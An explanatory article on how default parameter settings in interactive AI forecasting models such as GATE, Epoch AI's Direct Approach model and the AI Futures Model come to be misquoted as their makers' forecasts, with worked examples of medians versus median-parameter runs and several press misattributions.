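# Default settings in interactive AI forecasting models, and how they come to be quoted as the forecast

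## What is a default setting in a forecasting model, and what does its output mean?

An interactive forecasting model is a web page that computes a forecast from a set of equations and lets visitors change the numbers that go into them. Since 2023, researchers have published several about artificial intelligence, mostly to estimate when AI will be able to do nearly all human intellectual work and how quickly it will get there from partial automation. A number that a user or author can set, such as yearly growth in computing power, is called a parameter. Each parameter has a slider or a box, and when a visitor changes it, the page solves the equations again and redraws the chart.

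Suppose, as an invented example, that the largest AI training run today takes 10^26 arithmetic operations, a human-level system would need 10^32, and the largest run grows by a factor *g* every year. The wait is then 6 / log₁₀(*g*) years. If the default value of *g* is 4, the page first shows about 10 years. A visitor who moves the slider to 10 sees 6 years, and one who moves it to 2 sees about 20.

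A parameter's default value is the value someone chose for it to have when the page loads. The default run is the result the page shows when every parameter has its default value. People often quote the default run as the prediction of the model or of its makers. It may be neither, depending on who chose the values and which statistic the chart displays.

### Four models

In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2023) used the Full Takeoff Model to estimate how many years would separate AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks from AI that could automate all of them. The research group Epoch AI wrote the model's code and built a website with a "playground" where users can enter parameters.

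Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, released in May 2023, estimates how much computation it would take to train a language model whose scientific writing a human judge could not tell from an expert's. It then projects when developers will be able to afford that much computation. For each year, it gives the probability that "transformative" AI has arrived, meaning AI with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution.

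Epoch AI then released GATE, short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, in March 2025. It is an economic model built around a feedback loop in which investment buys computing power, computing power automates tasks, automation raises output, and the extra output pays for more investment.

The AI Futures Project, a small research group best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, released the AI Futures Model in December 2025. The model extrapolates the length of the coding tasks that AI systems can complete, accounts for AI speeding up AI research, and gives dates for milestones such as the Automated Coder, an AI that could replace a leading developer's whole coding staff.

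The default values in these tools come from different kinds of sources. GATE's default for the computation needed to automate every task is 10^36.5 operations. Epoch AI took the figure from a 2020 study by Ajeya Cotra that reasoned from the human brain and from evolution, and gave a range of 10^33 to 10^41 around it. The range spans eight orders of magnitude, but the input box shows only one number. In the Direct Approach model, several defaults came from a poll of Epoch AI's staff. One of these is the "slowdown factor", which is how much more text a human judge needs than a perfect reasoner would to spot a machine's writing. Epoch AI set its median at 53.1 and called it perhaps the most subjective parameter, since nobody had good data on it.

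A default can also be a choice between two assumptions. By default, GATE assumes that workers move without friction from automated tasks to the remaining ones. The alternative setting assumes that they cannot move at all, and Epoch AI considers both assumptions unrealistic.

### Five quantities that readers confuse

A year on a chart can stand for several different things. The definitions here follow the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (January 2026), which set out most of the distinctions after news coverage had mixed them up.

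The modal year is the single year in which a milestone is most likely to arrive, but it can still be an unlikely year. If a forecaster gives 12% to 2028 and less than that to every other year, 2028 is the mode, yet the forecaster thinks there is an 88% chance that the milestone will arrive in another year or not at all. Forecasts of AI milestones tend to have a long tail of late dates, which usually puts the mode well before the median.

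The median is the date by which the milestone has a 50% chance of arriving. A model's makers usually find it with a Monte Carlo simulation. They run the model many times, drawing the inputs at random from stated ranges each time, then sort the results and take the middle one. Because the draws are random, two simulations with identical settings give slightly different results. For this reason, *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, which used estimates from a forecasting tournament as inputs to the Direct Approach model, reports averages of five simulations.

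In a median-parameter run, the modeller sets every parameter to its median and runs the model once. This takes less computation than repeated runs and gives a single trajectory that is easy to draw and explain. The AI Futures Project warns that the date from this run can differ significantly from the median date.

The default run is the one a model's page shows when it opens, and the kind of result it gives varies by model. In the Direct Approach model, users set ranges for many inputs, so the default run was a Monte Carlo simulation with a median and a spread. GATE's default is a single run without random draws. The AI Futures Model's website used the median parameters of one author, Eli Lifland, as its default until January 2026, when the group switched to those of another author, Daniel Kokotajlo. A reader who knows only that a figure is "the default" therefore cannot tell whether it is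 a median or whose inputs it reflects.

The last is the author's overall view, which the AI Futures Project calls "all-things-considered". This is what the author expects to happen in the world after correcting the model's output for whatever the model leaves out. The corrections can go in opposite directions for different milestones, so one can't be inferred from another. In January 2026, Lifland's overall median for the Automated Coder was about 1.5 years later than the model's output. For a later milestone, an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, it was 1.5 years earlier. Lifland thought the model made progress between the two milestones too slow because it left out the automation of chip research and of the wider economy. The AI Futures Project's home page shows the team's own probabilities and links to the model separately.

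Mixing these quantities can make forecasters appear to have changed their minds when they have not. For example, a writer might compare last year's modal year with the year from this year's median-parameter run and report the difference as a change in the forecast.

### Why a run with median inputs can miss the median

Suppose a project has two stages, one after the other, and each takes 1, 2 or 9 years with equal chance. The median length of a stage is 2 years, so the median-parameter run gives 2 + 2 = 4 years. The two stages can combine in nine equally likely ways:

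| | Second stage: 1 year | Second stage: 2 years | Second stage: 9 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First stage: 1 year** | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| **First stage: 2 years** | 3 | 4 | 11 |
| **First stage: 9 years** | 10 | 11 | 18 |

In order, the totals are 2, 3, 3, 4, 10, 10, 11, 11 and 18. The median is 10 and the mean is 8. There is no single mode, since 3, 10 and 11 each appear twice. Someone using this small model to answer "how long?" could truthfully say 4, 8 or 10.

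The cause is skew. Each stage's short outcome (1 year) is one year below the median, while its long outcome (9 years) is seven years above it. Setting a stage to its median amounts to assuming that it won't take 9 years. The chance of that is 2/3 for one stage, but only 2/3 × 2/3, or 4/9, for both. The total is therefore more likely than not to include at least one 9-year stage, which makes its median 10 years. Means, unlike medians, can be added here. Each stage has a mean of 4 years, so the total has a mean of 8.

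More stages make it worse. With three of them the median-parameter run gives 6 years and the true median is 12.

The gap depends on how skewed the inputs are, whether they vary together, and how the model combines them. If each stage in the example takes 1, 2 or 3 years, there is no skew and both methods give 4 years. If the skew runs the other way, with stages of 1, 8 or 9 years, the median-parameter run gives 16 years while the true median is again 10, so the single run now overestimates the time. The stages also have to vary at least partly independently. With the original durations, if any delay to the first stage always delays the second equally, the only possible totals are 2, 4 and 18 years, and the true median is 4, the same as the single run. When independent inputs are multiplied and each is symmetric on a logarithmic scale, the median of the product equals the product of the medians,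 so there is no gap, however skewed the inputs look on an ordinary scale. Nobody can tell the size or direction of the gap just by looking at the sliders.

The Full Takeoff Model has a gap of this kind. Davidson got a takeoff of about 5 years with best-guess values for every parameter, but a median of about 3 years from a Monte Carlo simulation of 10,000 runs. For nearly every parameter, the simulation drew half its values from each side of the best guess, which makes the best guess the median. The 5-year figure is therefore close to the output of a median-parameter run.

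Davidson attributes the difference more to discarded runs than to skew. Some random combinations of inputs implied that AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of research and development. This was plainly false at the time, so the simulation discarded those combinations and drew again. The discarded runs tended to have a large distance between 20% and full automation. Without them, the median distance fell from a factor of 10,000 in computation to a factor of about 2,000, and the median takeoff fell to about 4 years. The final one-year reduction occurred because the simulation, unlike the best-guess run, allowed for AI research being easier to automate than the rest of the economy.

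Davidson gave an overall view in a separate table, where the median was also 3 years but the range was wider. The simulation's 10th and 90th percentiles were 0.8 and 12.5 years. Davidson's were 0.3 and 20, partly to allow for a sudden jump in capabilities and partly to allow for delays that the model ignores. Quoting "3 years" therefore gives Davidson's median correctly but may still give a poor idea of what Davidson believed.

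Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, which announced the website, singles out the Monte Carlo analysis as especially important because it summarises the most plausible scenarios under the model. But the website puts that analysis in a section of reports, separate from the playground. A visitor who loads Davidson's best guesses in the playground gets the 5-year figure.

### How a default run becomes "the forecast"

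An interactive model cannot draw a curve without a value for every parameter, and there are many. Epoch AI lists 19 defaults for GATE's automation, computing and chip-research parameters alone. Designers therefore have to supply default values, unless they leave the chart blank until the visitor enters something.

A visitor who copies the headline year leaves out the settings it depends on, which is reasonable because a table of settings doesn't fit in a sentence. Epoch AI wrote that "under default parameter values" the Direct Approach model gave a high chance of transformative AI by 2050, and added that readers should not take the outputs as the authors' all-things-considered views. It similarly describes GATE's outputs as conditional forecasts, not its own forecasts.

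Two write-ups of the Direct Approach model describe its default output differently. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* says that Epoch's default inputs produce a 70% chance of transformative AI by 2050, which makes clear that the figure depends on those inputs. *Now THIS is forecasting*, a careful explainer published by Convergence Analysis in May 2024, presents the default result, a 50% chance by 2033, as the forecast that "the Epoch authors arrive at". It adds further down that those authors place little weight on any specific bottom line, but a reader in a hurry will take away "Epoch forecasts 2033" and miss that caveat.

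Later writers then cite the copy. They have only a year and a name, so they cannot tell which parameters produced the year, who chose them, or whether it was a median or the result of a single run. The name can also be wrong, as when newspapers in January 2026 reported Lifland's settings as Kokotajlo's prediction.

Going back to the tool may not help, because defaults change. The Full Takeoff Model originally assumed that effective compute, meaning computing power multiplied by gains from better algorithms, grew about 2.5-fold a year. *Takeoff speeds update*, a later revision with newer data, raised that to about 12-fold and moved full automation of the economy to around 2030. Epoch AI raised the Direct Approach model's default growth rates for investment and algorithmic progress in October 2023, and the model's page now gives a median of 2029 instead of 2033. Visitors to that page can no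 longer move the sliders to see what the figure depends on, because Epoch AI switched them off when it rebuilt its website in March 2024. The code is still available, but the page shows only the forecast produced by Epoch AI's own values.

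## How did one author's settings get reported as another author's forecast?

Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo had separately estimated the AI Futures Model's parameters, and the site showed Lifland's medians by default when it went online at the end of December 2025. According to the AI Futures Project, text at the top left of the page clearly identified them as Lifland's. But reporters knew Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the group and was the lead author of *AI 2027*. In early January, several outlets used dates from the new model to report that Kokotajlo had changed his mind.

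### Two authors, four dates

Most of the confusion concerned the Automated Coder, a system that could replace an AI company's whole coding staff. To qualify in the model, AI working alone on 5% of the company's computing power must get as much coding done as the human coders would without AI.

In December 2025 the two authors gave these medians for the milestone:

| | Model's median with this author's parameters | Author's overall median |
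|---|---|---|
| **Kokotajlo** | 2029 | 2030 |
| **Lifland** | late 2030 | mid-2032 |

Lifland and Kokotajlo used the same equations but put in different numbers and adjusted the results by different amounts. Lifland added a year and a half, mainly to allow for undiscovered mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data. Experience with the previous model encouraged this adjustment. That model had given December 2028 for a similar milestone, while Lifland had said 2030, and by late 2025 Lifland thought the later date looked closer to the truth. Kokotajlo added one year out of similar caution, despite a gut feeling that the milestone was nearer than the model implied.

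Only one of the four dates in the table, 2030, was Kokotajlo's forecast. The site's opening display showed a fifth number, the result of a single run with all of Lifland's parameters at their medians.

### What the outlets printed

In its January correction, the AI Futures Project named the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post, the Daily Mirror and the business magazine Inc, and sorted their mistakes by type:

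| | Implied that the group had been confident in 2027 | Compared the old most likely year with the new median-parameter run | Presented Lifland's default run as Kokotajlo's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Guardian** | yes | yes | yes |
| **Independent** | | yes | yes |
| **Washington Post** | | yes | yes |
| **Daily Mirror** | yes | yes | yes |
| **Inc** | yes | | |

The Washington Post correctly attributed the forecast to Kokotajlo, but the group faulted it for comparing the old most likely year with a different statistic, the new medians he had posted on X.

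The headlines may help explain how this happened. The Guardian's was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity", and the Mirror and Inc also made one expert the subject. A story about one person revising a date has no obvious place to mention a second author's settings.

The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* is a milder case of misattribution than the group's complaint suggests. The article introduces Kokotajlo as project leader and gives his prediction as "around 2030". It later reports that AI could code autonomously in the 2030s and that superintelligence would arrive in 2034, and it credits both dates to the group's updated model, not to Kokotajlo. But it never mentions Lifland or says that the dates depend on anyone's settings. Kokotajlo is the only forecaster from the group who appears in the article, so most readers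 would assume the model's dates were his.

The article combines details that don't match. It presents Kokotajlo's remark that things were going "somewhat slower" than the scenario as an explanation of the December update, but the AI Futures Project's record of past forecasts dates that remark to November, before the model was out. The article also reports "about a three-year delay" in the same sentence as the 2034 date for superintelligence. Superintelligence arrives in 2027 in the original scenario, so a move to 2034 would be a delay of seven years. Three years is roughly the gap between 2027 and Kokotajlo's "around 2030".

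Other outlets did not distinguish the model from its makers. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) carried Kokotajlo's photograph and a line about a "Leading AI Doomsayer" rethinking the timeline. TechCentral.ie reported that "Kokotajlo and his colleagues" had revised their predictions and now expected autonomous coding in the early 2030s, and that this pushed superintelligence to 2034.

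The 2034 date, which appears to come from the default run, was not Lifland's view either. In January, Lifland's overall median for an AI as good as top human experts was the start of 2035. That was 1.5 years earlier than the model's output, so the model's median must have been around mid-2036. Superintelligence is a harder milestone, so its median can't be earlier. The single run therefore reached superintelligence at least two years before the median simulation did.

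### How much of the delay was real?

In AXRP's *50* (2026), an episode of a podcast about AI risk, Lifland explained that the scenario's 2027 timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing in January 2024. By the time the scenario came out in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028, though 2027 was still the group's most likely year. In November 2025, the team added a note saying so to the top of *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), describing their medians as "somewhat longer". The group also accepts part of the blame, because it had not prominently reported its old medians or its new most likely year. A journalist who wanted to compare like with like would have had to search for the figures.

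For coding, it is possible to split the apparent delay roughly. The group's own charts count a bare year as the middle of that year, which puts the old most likely date at mid-2027. With Lifland's median parameters, the new model gave December 2031 for the "superhuman coder", a slightly stronger milestone than the Automated Coder. A reader who took the second date as Kokotajlo's would see a delay of about four and a half years, made up as follows:

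| Part of the apparent delay | From | To | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting from the most likely year instead of Kokotajlo's median | mid-2027 | mid-2028 | 1 |
| Kokotajlo's actual change of view | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | 2 |
| Using the run with Lifland's parameters instead of Kokotajlo's overall view | mid-2030 | December 2031 | 1.5 |

On these figures, less than half of the delay came from a change in what Kokotajlo believed. The split is only approximate because the milestones don't quite match. Kokotajlo's 2028 median was for general-purpose AI, not for coding alone, and the Automated Coder should arrive a little before the superhuman coder. For general-purpose AI, where the group has a continuous record, Kokotajlo's median moved back about two and a half years, from 2028 to December 2030.

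Naming Lifland in the articles would have fixed the attribution but made the comparison worse. Lifland's median for the superhuman coder was already 2030 in April 2025, so measuring from 2027 would have overstated the change in Lifland's forecast by three years.

The model's output did move by about as much as the coverage implied. The April 2025 version, also run with Lifland's medians, gave January 2027 for the superhuman coder if AI progress on long tasks kept speeding up, and September 2028 if it stayed exponential. The new version gave December 2031, three to five years later. The authors' own forecasts moved less because they had never fully trusted the earlier output.

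The shift came largely from corrections to the model, though eWeek's headline, "AI progression may be buying humanity time", presented it as news about AI progress itself. The group attributed about one year of the five-year version of the gap to revised parameter estimates, and another to lower projections of the computing power and staff that the leading developer would have. The other three came from changes to the equations. The old model had overstated how much AI would speed up its own development before coding was fully automated, partly because of a bug, and it had left out the computing power that experiments need.

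### Changing the default to match the name

The group emailed each publication. Only one replied, and it denied any error in its article. In the same month, the AI Futures Project made Kokotajlo's parameters the site's default "to reduce confusion".

Switching the defaults was a sensible fix for this specific mistake. Journalists were going to name Kokotajlo no matter what was written on the page, and after the switch, a reporter who copied the opening date and credited him would at least be reporting a date based on his inputs.

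But the switch moved the site's opening forecast earlier even though nobody had changed their mind and no equation had changed. The model's median for the Automated Coder was late 2030 with Lifland's parameters and 2029 with Kokotajlo's. Someone who visited in December and again in February could easily have concluded that the group now expected faster progress. The switch also did not close the gap between the model's output and its author's overall view, which for Kokotajlo was a year. And the site still opened with one person's values, although it carries the whole group's name. Kokotajlo's dates are the earliest in the group, so a reporter who copies the default and writes "the AI Futures Project predicts" now reports the early end of the group's range.

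### New numbers in April

By April the authors really had changed their forecasts, but in the opposite direction from the January headlines. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both starting points are a few months earlier than the overall medians the authors gave in December, so even the group's own figures don't match exactly from one post to the next.

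Much of the new evidence came from METR, the organisation that measures the task lengths the model extrapolates. METR calls these lengths "time horizons" and measures them by how long a task would take a skilled person. Kokotajlo and Lifland had both estimated that the horizon doubled every 5.5 months. Kokotajlo now shortened his estimate to 4 months and Lifland shortened his to 4.5.

Kokotajlo also lowered the requirement for an AI to count as an Automated Coder. In the December settings, it had to succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person three years. After seeing what Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 could do, Kokotajlo cut the task length to one year. No measurement determines where the threshold should be, so this was a personal judgement. With Kokotajlo's parameters as the default, such a judgement could change the first date that every visitor saw.

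### When the default is a method

The August version brought a third set of parameters, from Brendan Halstead, and two new ways to work out when the Automated Coder arrives. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, gave these overall views:

| | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Kokotajlo** | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
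| **Halstead** | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| **Lifland** | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three authors' early dates are within five months of each other, but their late dates are forty years apart. A single opening date can't show both the agreement and the disagreement, whichever author it comes from.

The new methods address a problem in the original model. To predict when the Automated Coder will arrive, the model needs an estimate of how much effective compute it would take to build one. The first version based this estimate on time horizons, which required guessing what length of task corresponds to full automation of coding. Lifland and colleagues came to see this as a serious weakness, since it isn't clear that any finite length does. People also disagree sharply about whether time horizons will grow exponentially or faster.

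One alternative uses the leading AI company's revenue. The authors extrapolate how revenue rises with AI capability and guess how much the company would be earning when it first had an Automated Coder. They prefer to use "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means no speed-up, so they track uplift minus 1 and estimate how long it takes to double.

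They also published a simplified version that needs only three numbers. If today's uplift is *u*, the gain doubles every *d* months, and an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of *U*, then the wait in months is

*d* × log₂((*U* − 1) / (*u* − 1)).

Kokotajlo's medians were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 at the milestone. The gain, which is the uplift minus 1, has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028 when counted from August 2026. In the full model, the doubling time can also shorten as AI takes over more of the work.

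Since August the site has opened on the uplift method, with time horizons and revenue in a dropdown menu above the second graph. The default is therefore a choice of method as well as a set of numbers, and visitors are less likely to notice the method. They can see a doubling time of 5 months and change it if they think it is too short, but if they doubt that uplift is the right thing to extrapolate, they have to realise that the page could have started from something else.

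In August this choice happened to matter little, because all three methods gave similar dates for the Automated Coder. The agreement surprised the authors, who found it mildly encouraging. But the choice can matter a great deal. In December, when Kokotajlo replaced the faster-than-exponential growth of time horizons with exponential growth and kept every other parameter the same, the date for the Automated Coder moved from 2029 to 2034. That was a bigger shift than the one from replacing all of Kokotajlo's parameters with Lifland's.

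The new version also put more steps between the opening display and what an author believes. The display uses one of three methods, while each author's model forecast is a weighted mix of all three, which the author then adjusts to reach an overall view. Kokotajlo moved the model's date by only a month. Halstead thought the model's forecast was too confident and cut its 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%.

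Even the meaning of the authors' overall view changed in August. Until then, they had never settled whether they were predicting what would actually happen or what would happen if AI development went as fast as is technically feasible. They chose the second, so their dates now assume that pace. The sentence "Kokotajlo expects an Automated Coder by November 2027" has the correct name and date but leaves out that condition.

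### The November reversal

The August forecasts were out of date in less than three months. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Even with Kokotajlo's August parameters, the most aggressive of the three sets, the model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

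The authors did not have time to work out new parameters, so they kept the August ranges and discarded every simulated run that failed to match METR's estimate, much as Davidson had discarded runs that contradicted the present. The remaining runs gave a median of February 2027 for the Superhuman AI Researcher, an AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. That date is based on fewer than one in 25 of the runs, even with Kokotajlo's settings. It moved later when the authors also required the runs to match an estimate for May 2026. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and the middle of 2028.

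Lifland and colleagues concluded that the Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive during 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. In August, Kokotajlo had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, and the other authors had given it a lower chance. After 10 November, a writer who ran the model on any of the August settings would have been quoting a forecast that its author had dropped, even if the writer credited the right author.

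## Why was the GATE model quoted for numbers its makers did not believe?

GATE is Epoch AI's model of AI and economic growth. Unlike the AI Futures Model, whose default inputs one of its authors believed, GATE had default inputs whose combined result Epoch AI thought extremely unlikely. In GATE's default run, world output grows by 23% in 2027, compared with a historical average of about 3% a year. Bloggers, economists and an online magazine quoted the default results, often without indicating that Epoch AI didn't expect them.

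### How GATE gets its numbers

In GATE's loop of investment and automation, part of the effective compute trains more capable AI systems, which raises the share of the economy's tasks that AI can do. The rest runs those systems as digital workers on the tasks they can already do. People, digital workers and ordinary capital together produce the world's output. An imaginary "social planner" decides each year how much the world consumes and how much it invests, and in what, choosing the path that gives a typical household the most benefit from consumption over time.

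By default, GATE's planner knows the future perfectly, including that AI will eventually be able to do every task. The world's workers earn about $50 trillion a year, and AI could take over most of that work, so the planner is willing to spend huge sums to get there sooner. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025), written by two people who had worked on the model, puts the optimal AI investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, or about 24% of world output. GATE's default inputs for actual spending at the start of 2025 total only about $300 billion, most of it for making computing hardware and the rest for research. The planner therefore raises AI investment about eightyfold immediately.

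The default run's high growth follows from the scale of its spending. Annual growth can pass 20% when AI can do only 30% of tasks. It passes 30%, the usual threshold for "explosive" growth, when AI can do between 50% and 70% of tasks. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham 2025) gives the default result as 30% annual growth by 2035.

The $25 trillion is what a perfectly informed planner ought to spend, not an estimate of what investors would spend. Actual spending in 2025 was far lower. The 23% growth figure for 2027 depends heavily on the $25 trillion being invested, so anyone who quoted it after 2025 was quoting a forecast whose condition had not been met.

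### What Epoch AI told its readers

Epoch AI released GATE in March 2025 with an announcement on X, a launch post, documentation and an online playground. The launch post was Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025). Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues (2025) wrote the technical paper, also called *GATE*. Potlogea and Ho's article followed in June. These sources described the results in quite different ways:

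| | Description of the results | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| **Announcement on X** | GATE "predicts" 30% annual growth | None in the sentences that others quoted |
| **Launch post** | Growth of 2 to 20 times the recent average | Readers should not treat the results as precise predictions |
| **Technical paper** | The playground presents "forecasts" | A long section on the model's limitations |
| **Documentation** | "Conditional forecasts" | The results are not Epoch AI's forecasts, and the numbers are "uncertain and unreliable" |
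| **June article** | 23% growth in 2027 | "Extremely unlikely" |

Epoch AI did warn people. In the launch post, it used the planner's spending as an example of an unrealistic result. It gave the figure there as 20% of world output, or nearly $20 trillion, so the default number differed a little between its own articles. Such warnings may or may not change what readers take away, but a careful reader of the longer documents would have known not to call 30% Epoch AI's forecast.

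In the announcement, as Cunningham quotes it, GATE "predicts trillion-dollar infrastructure investments, 30% annual growth, and full automation in decades". The launch post doesn't give 30% as a result. It gives a range of 2 to 20 times average growth, which is roughly 6% to 60% a year. People who wrote "30%" therefore probably got it from the playground or from the announcement, which gave the number without its conditions.

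One defence is that economists say a model "predicts" whatever follows from its assumptions, whether or not they expect it to happen. But most people on X don't read the word that way, and the announcement also described GATE as showing how AI "will" affect growth. It could easily have added "under default parameters", since Epoch AI had used nearly the same phrase about its Direct Approach model two years earlier.

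The June article sent a mixed message too. Potlogea and Ho called the default growth path "far too aggressive to be plausible", yet they used the same simulations to argue that the world may be investing far too little in AI. They told readers to forget about investments of $500 billion, because much larger ones could easily be justified. They presented this as a qualitative lesson, which is reasonable in principle, since a model can get the direction right even if its timing is wrong. But their argument relies on the investment figure being very large, so it's hard to make while asking others not to quote that figure.

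Cunningham quotes Ege Erdil, who started the project, as writing "i don't personally predict 30% mean annual gdp growth in the US" over the next ten years. Erdil added that the model does give this result with some reasonable parameter values, but that such growth would probably take longer to arrive and the model itself might be wrong.

### What happened to the numbers

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz kept the most important qualifier in *On Not Feeling the AGI* (2025), which gives GATE's "default result" as roughly 30% additional growth a year and points out that the model leaves out regulatory, legal and social frictions. Mowshowitz's main worry was that, without those frictions, GATE could not help show what to expect if growth doesn't take off. The one mistake is the word "additional", because the announcement was about 30% growth in total, which is about 27 percentage points more than usual.

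The economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin discussed GATE on their podcast, Justified Posteriors, soon after its release. On the show, they state their beliefs before discussing a paper and then report whether it changed their minds. In the episode, *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* (2025), one of the two beliefs they tested was the default figure of 23% growth in 2027, which Benzell introduced as what the model "actually" predicts. Within a few exchanges they were calling it 27%, probably because the year was 2027, and both kept using that number. They put the chance of such growth at about one in a thousand. After going through the paper, Fradkin had barely changed his view, and Benzell felt slightly less persuaded than before.

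Potlogea and Ho also thought the figure extremely unlikely, so on this point the hosts were testing a claim that neither side believed. The hosts also tried settings other than the defaults in the playground, and Benzell found that even the most pessimistic ones it allowed gave 10% growth in 2030. Benzell argued that a good model should allow for a future in which growth never takes off. Near the end, Fradkin mentioned that plenty of people at Epoch AI expected a takeoff lasting about 30 years, not two. Someone who read only the episode's description would have seen the 23% figure but not that remark.

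Cunningham's page shows how a number can be quoted without its qualification even when the author includes one. It opens with a table of 14 forecasts, in which GATE appears as "+30%" in a column headed "Annual Excess Growth". The next highest entry is 18%, and the other twelve are all below 3%. The table does not mark the 30% as the result of a default run. Erdil's remark and a mention of the default parameters appear in a summary much further down the page, so anyone who copies just the table omits them.

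The figures in the table also measure different things. Most are averages over a period, often a decade. Daron Acemoglu's 0.07% a year is a total gain of 0.71% spread over ten years. But GATE's 30% is the rate that growth reaches by 2035, according to the summary. The column heading also presents this total growth rate as an increase on top of normal growth, as Mowshowitz's "additional" does.

The summary also quotes two results from Epoch AI one after the other, but leaves out the words explaining that they come from different runs. The first run uses the defaults, and growth may exceed 20% when AI can do 30% of tasks. The second adds three restraints on growth, and growth is 12% when AI can do 40%. Without that explanation, growth appears to fall as automation spreads.

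By May 2026 the caveats had disappeared. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) reports that published forecasts of AI's contribution to annual growth range from 0.1% to 30%. The upper figure is almost certainly GATE's, because Epoch AI is among the listed sources and the next highest forecast in the article is 18%. The article applies each growth rate to the US economy through 2035 and gets a gap of nearly a quadrillion dollars. The top figure has a large effect on that gap, because an economy that grows by 30% a year is almost 14 times as large after ten years, while one that grows by 2% a year is only 22% larger. The article discloses that GATE models the whole world rather than the United States, but not that the figure came from a default run or that Epoch AI had disowned such figures as forecasts.

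AI Frontiers also groups Epoch AI with researchers who ask what happens if AI automates the production of ideas. GATE mostly leaves this effect out. It includes research on chips and AI software, but it holds productivity in the rest of the economy constant, and its growth comes mainly from adding digital workers. Erdil and colleagues list this omission first among the model's structural limitations. The article therefore took a number that came mainly from adding digital workers and explained it by the automation of ideas.

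### The three add-ons

Epoch AI's researchers knew while building GATE that its default results were too aggressive. Potlogea and Ho explain that the team looked for missing forces that might "tame" the results. The team built three optional add-ons but left them all off by default.

The first is a "wedge" on research. Companies can't capture the full value of their discoveries, because competitors and the public benefit too, so they may spend less on research than would be best for everyone. The wedge makes the planner underestimate the return on research by a factor the user chooses. GATE works out the planner's whole investment path from that mistaken belief, which the planner never corrects, and then calculates what would really happen if the planner followed it.

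The second makes investors uncertain about how much work AI will ever be able to do. A user might enter a 50% chance that automation stops at 30% of tasks and a 50% chance that it reaches 100%. If automation passes 30%, investors become certain that it will reach 100%.

The third stops workers from moving to new tasks when AI takes over their old ones. (The technical paper counts only two add-ons and treats this as a setting in the main model.) Its effect depends on how GATE combines work on different tasks:

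*T* = (∫ *Tᵢ*^ρ d*i*)^(1/ρ)

Here *Tᵢ* is the labour on task *i*, *T* is the total effective labour, and ρ is −0.65 by default. Because ρ is negative, the tasks with the least labour limit the total. If AI supplies unlimited labour for a share *f* of tasks, those tasks drop out of the sum, and the total depends on how many people work on the rest.

If workers can move freely, they shift to the remaining tasks, and effective labour rises to (1 − *f*)^(1/ρ − 1) times its level without automation. If they can't move, it rises to only (1 − *f*)^(1/ρ) times that level. When AI can do 40% of tasks, these limits are about 3.7 and 2.2. Labour has a weight of 0.65 in GATE's production function, so with the same amount of ordinary capital, output could grow to about 2.3 times its original level if workers can move and 1.7 times if they can't. The add-on therefore removes about half of the possible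 gain at 40% automation.

Potlogea and Ho tested the add-ons with a research wedge of 10 and the 50:50 beliefs described above. The wedge alone barely changed investment in 2025. The wedge and the uncertainty together cut it from 24% of world output to about 15%, which is still more than 50 times actual spending. With all three add-ons, growth was 12% a year when AI could do 40% of tasks, about as fast as the East Asian economies grew at their 20th-century peaks. Growth still became explosive around full automation.

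This test involves less uncertainty than it seems to. Epoch AI explains in the documentation that automation in GATE always eventually reaches the highest limit that investors consider possible. In Potlogea and Ho's test, the future in which AI stalls at 30% therefore never happens. By the time AI can do 40% of tasks, investors already know that it will be able to do the rest. Their earlier doubts have slowed investment, but the 12% figure is for growth after those doubts have gone. A user who wants to simulate stalled automation has to rule out full automation from the start.

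### Should the add-ons have been on by default?

Potlogea and Ho left out restraints that would have brought growth down because they wanted to learn what a fairly standard growth model implied about AI, without pushing it towards particular numbers. The more restraints they added, the harder it would be to know whether they were just producing the answer they wanted.

There is a good case for leaving GATE's optional restraints on growth off by default. Nobody has solid data for choosing a research wedge of 10 over one of 2 or 20, and the add-on that stops workers from changing tasks rests on an extreme assumption. GATE also leaves out forces that could make growth faster, such as AI-driven discoveries outside the AI industry. Switching on every restraint without adding those forces would have biased the model toward slower growth.

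But turning the add-ons off is also a choice of assumptions. It means assuming that investment decisions reflect the full social value of research, that investors are certain AI will eventually do every job, and that displaced workers move to other tasks without difficulty. Few people believe any of this. The team also built the add-ons because it found the results without them implausible, so the default run was hardly a neutral starting point.

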